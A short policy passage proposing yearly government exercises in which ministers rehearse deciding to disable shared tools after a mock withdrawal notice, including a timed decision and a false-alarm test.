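Ministers need to rehearse the decision to disable the tools as much as the tools' shutdown needs testing. A yearly exercise could start with a mock notice of withdrawal and measure how long each government takes to decide. If the Dutch cabinet needed six weeks, its allies would want to learn that before a real crisis. The exercise should also include a false alarm, to test whether ministers would leave a compliant state's tools running.
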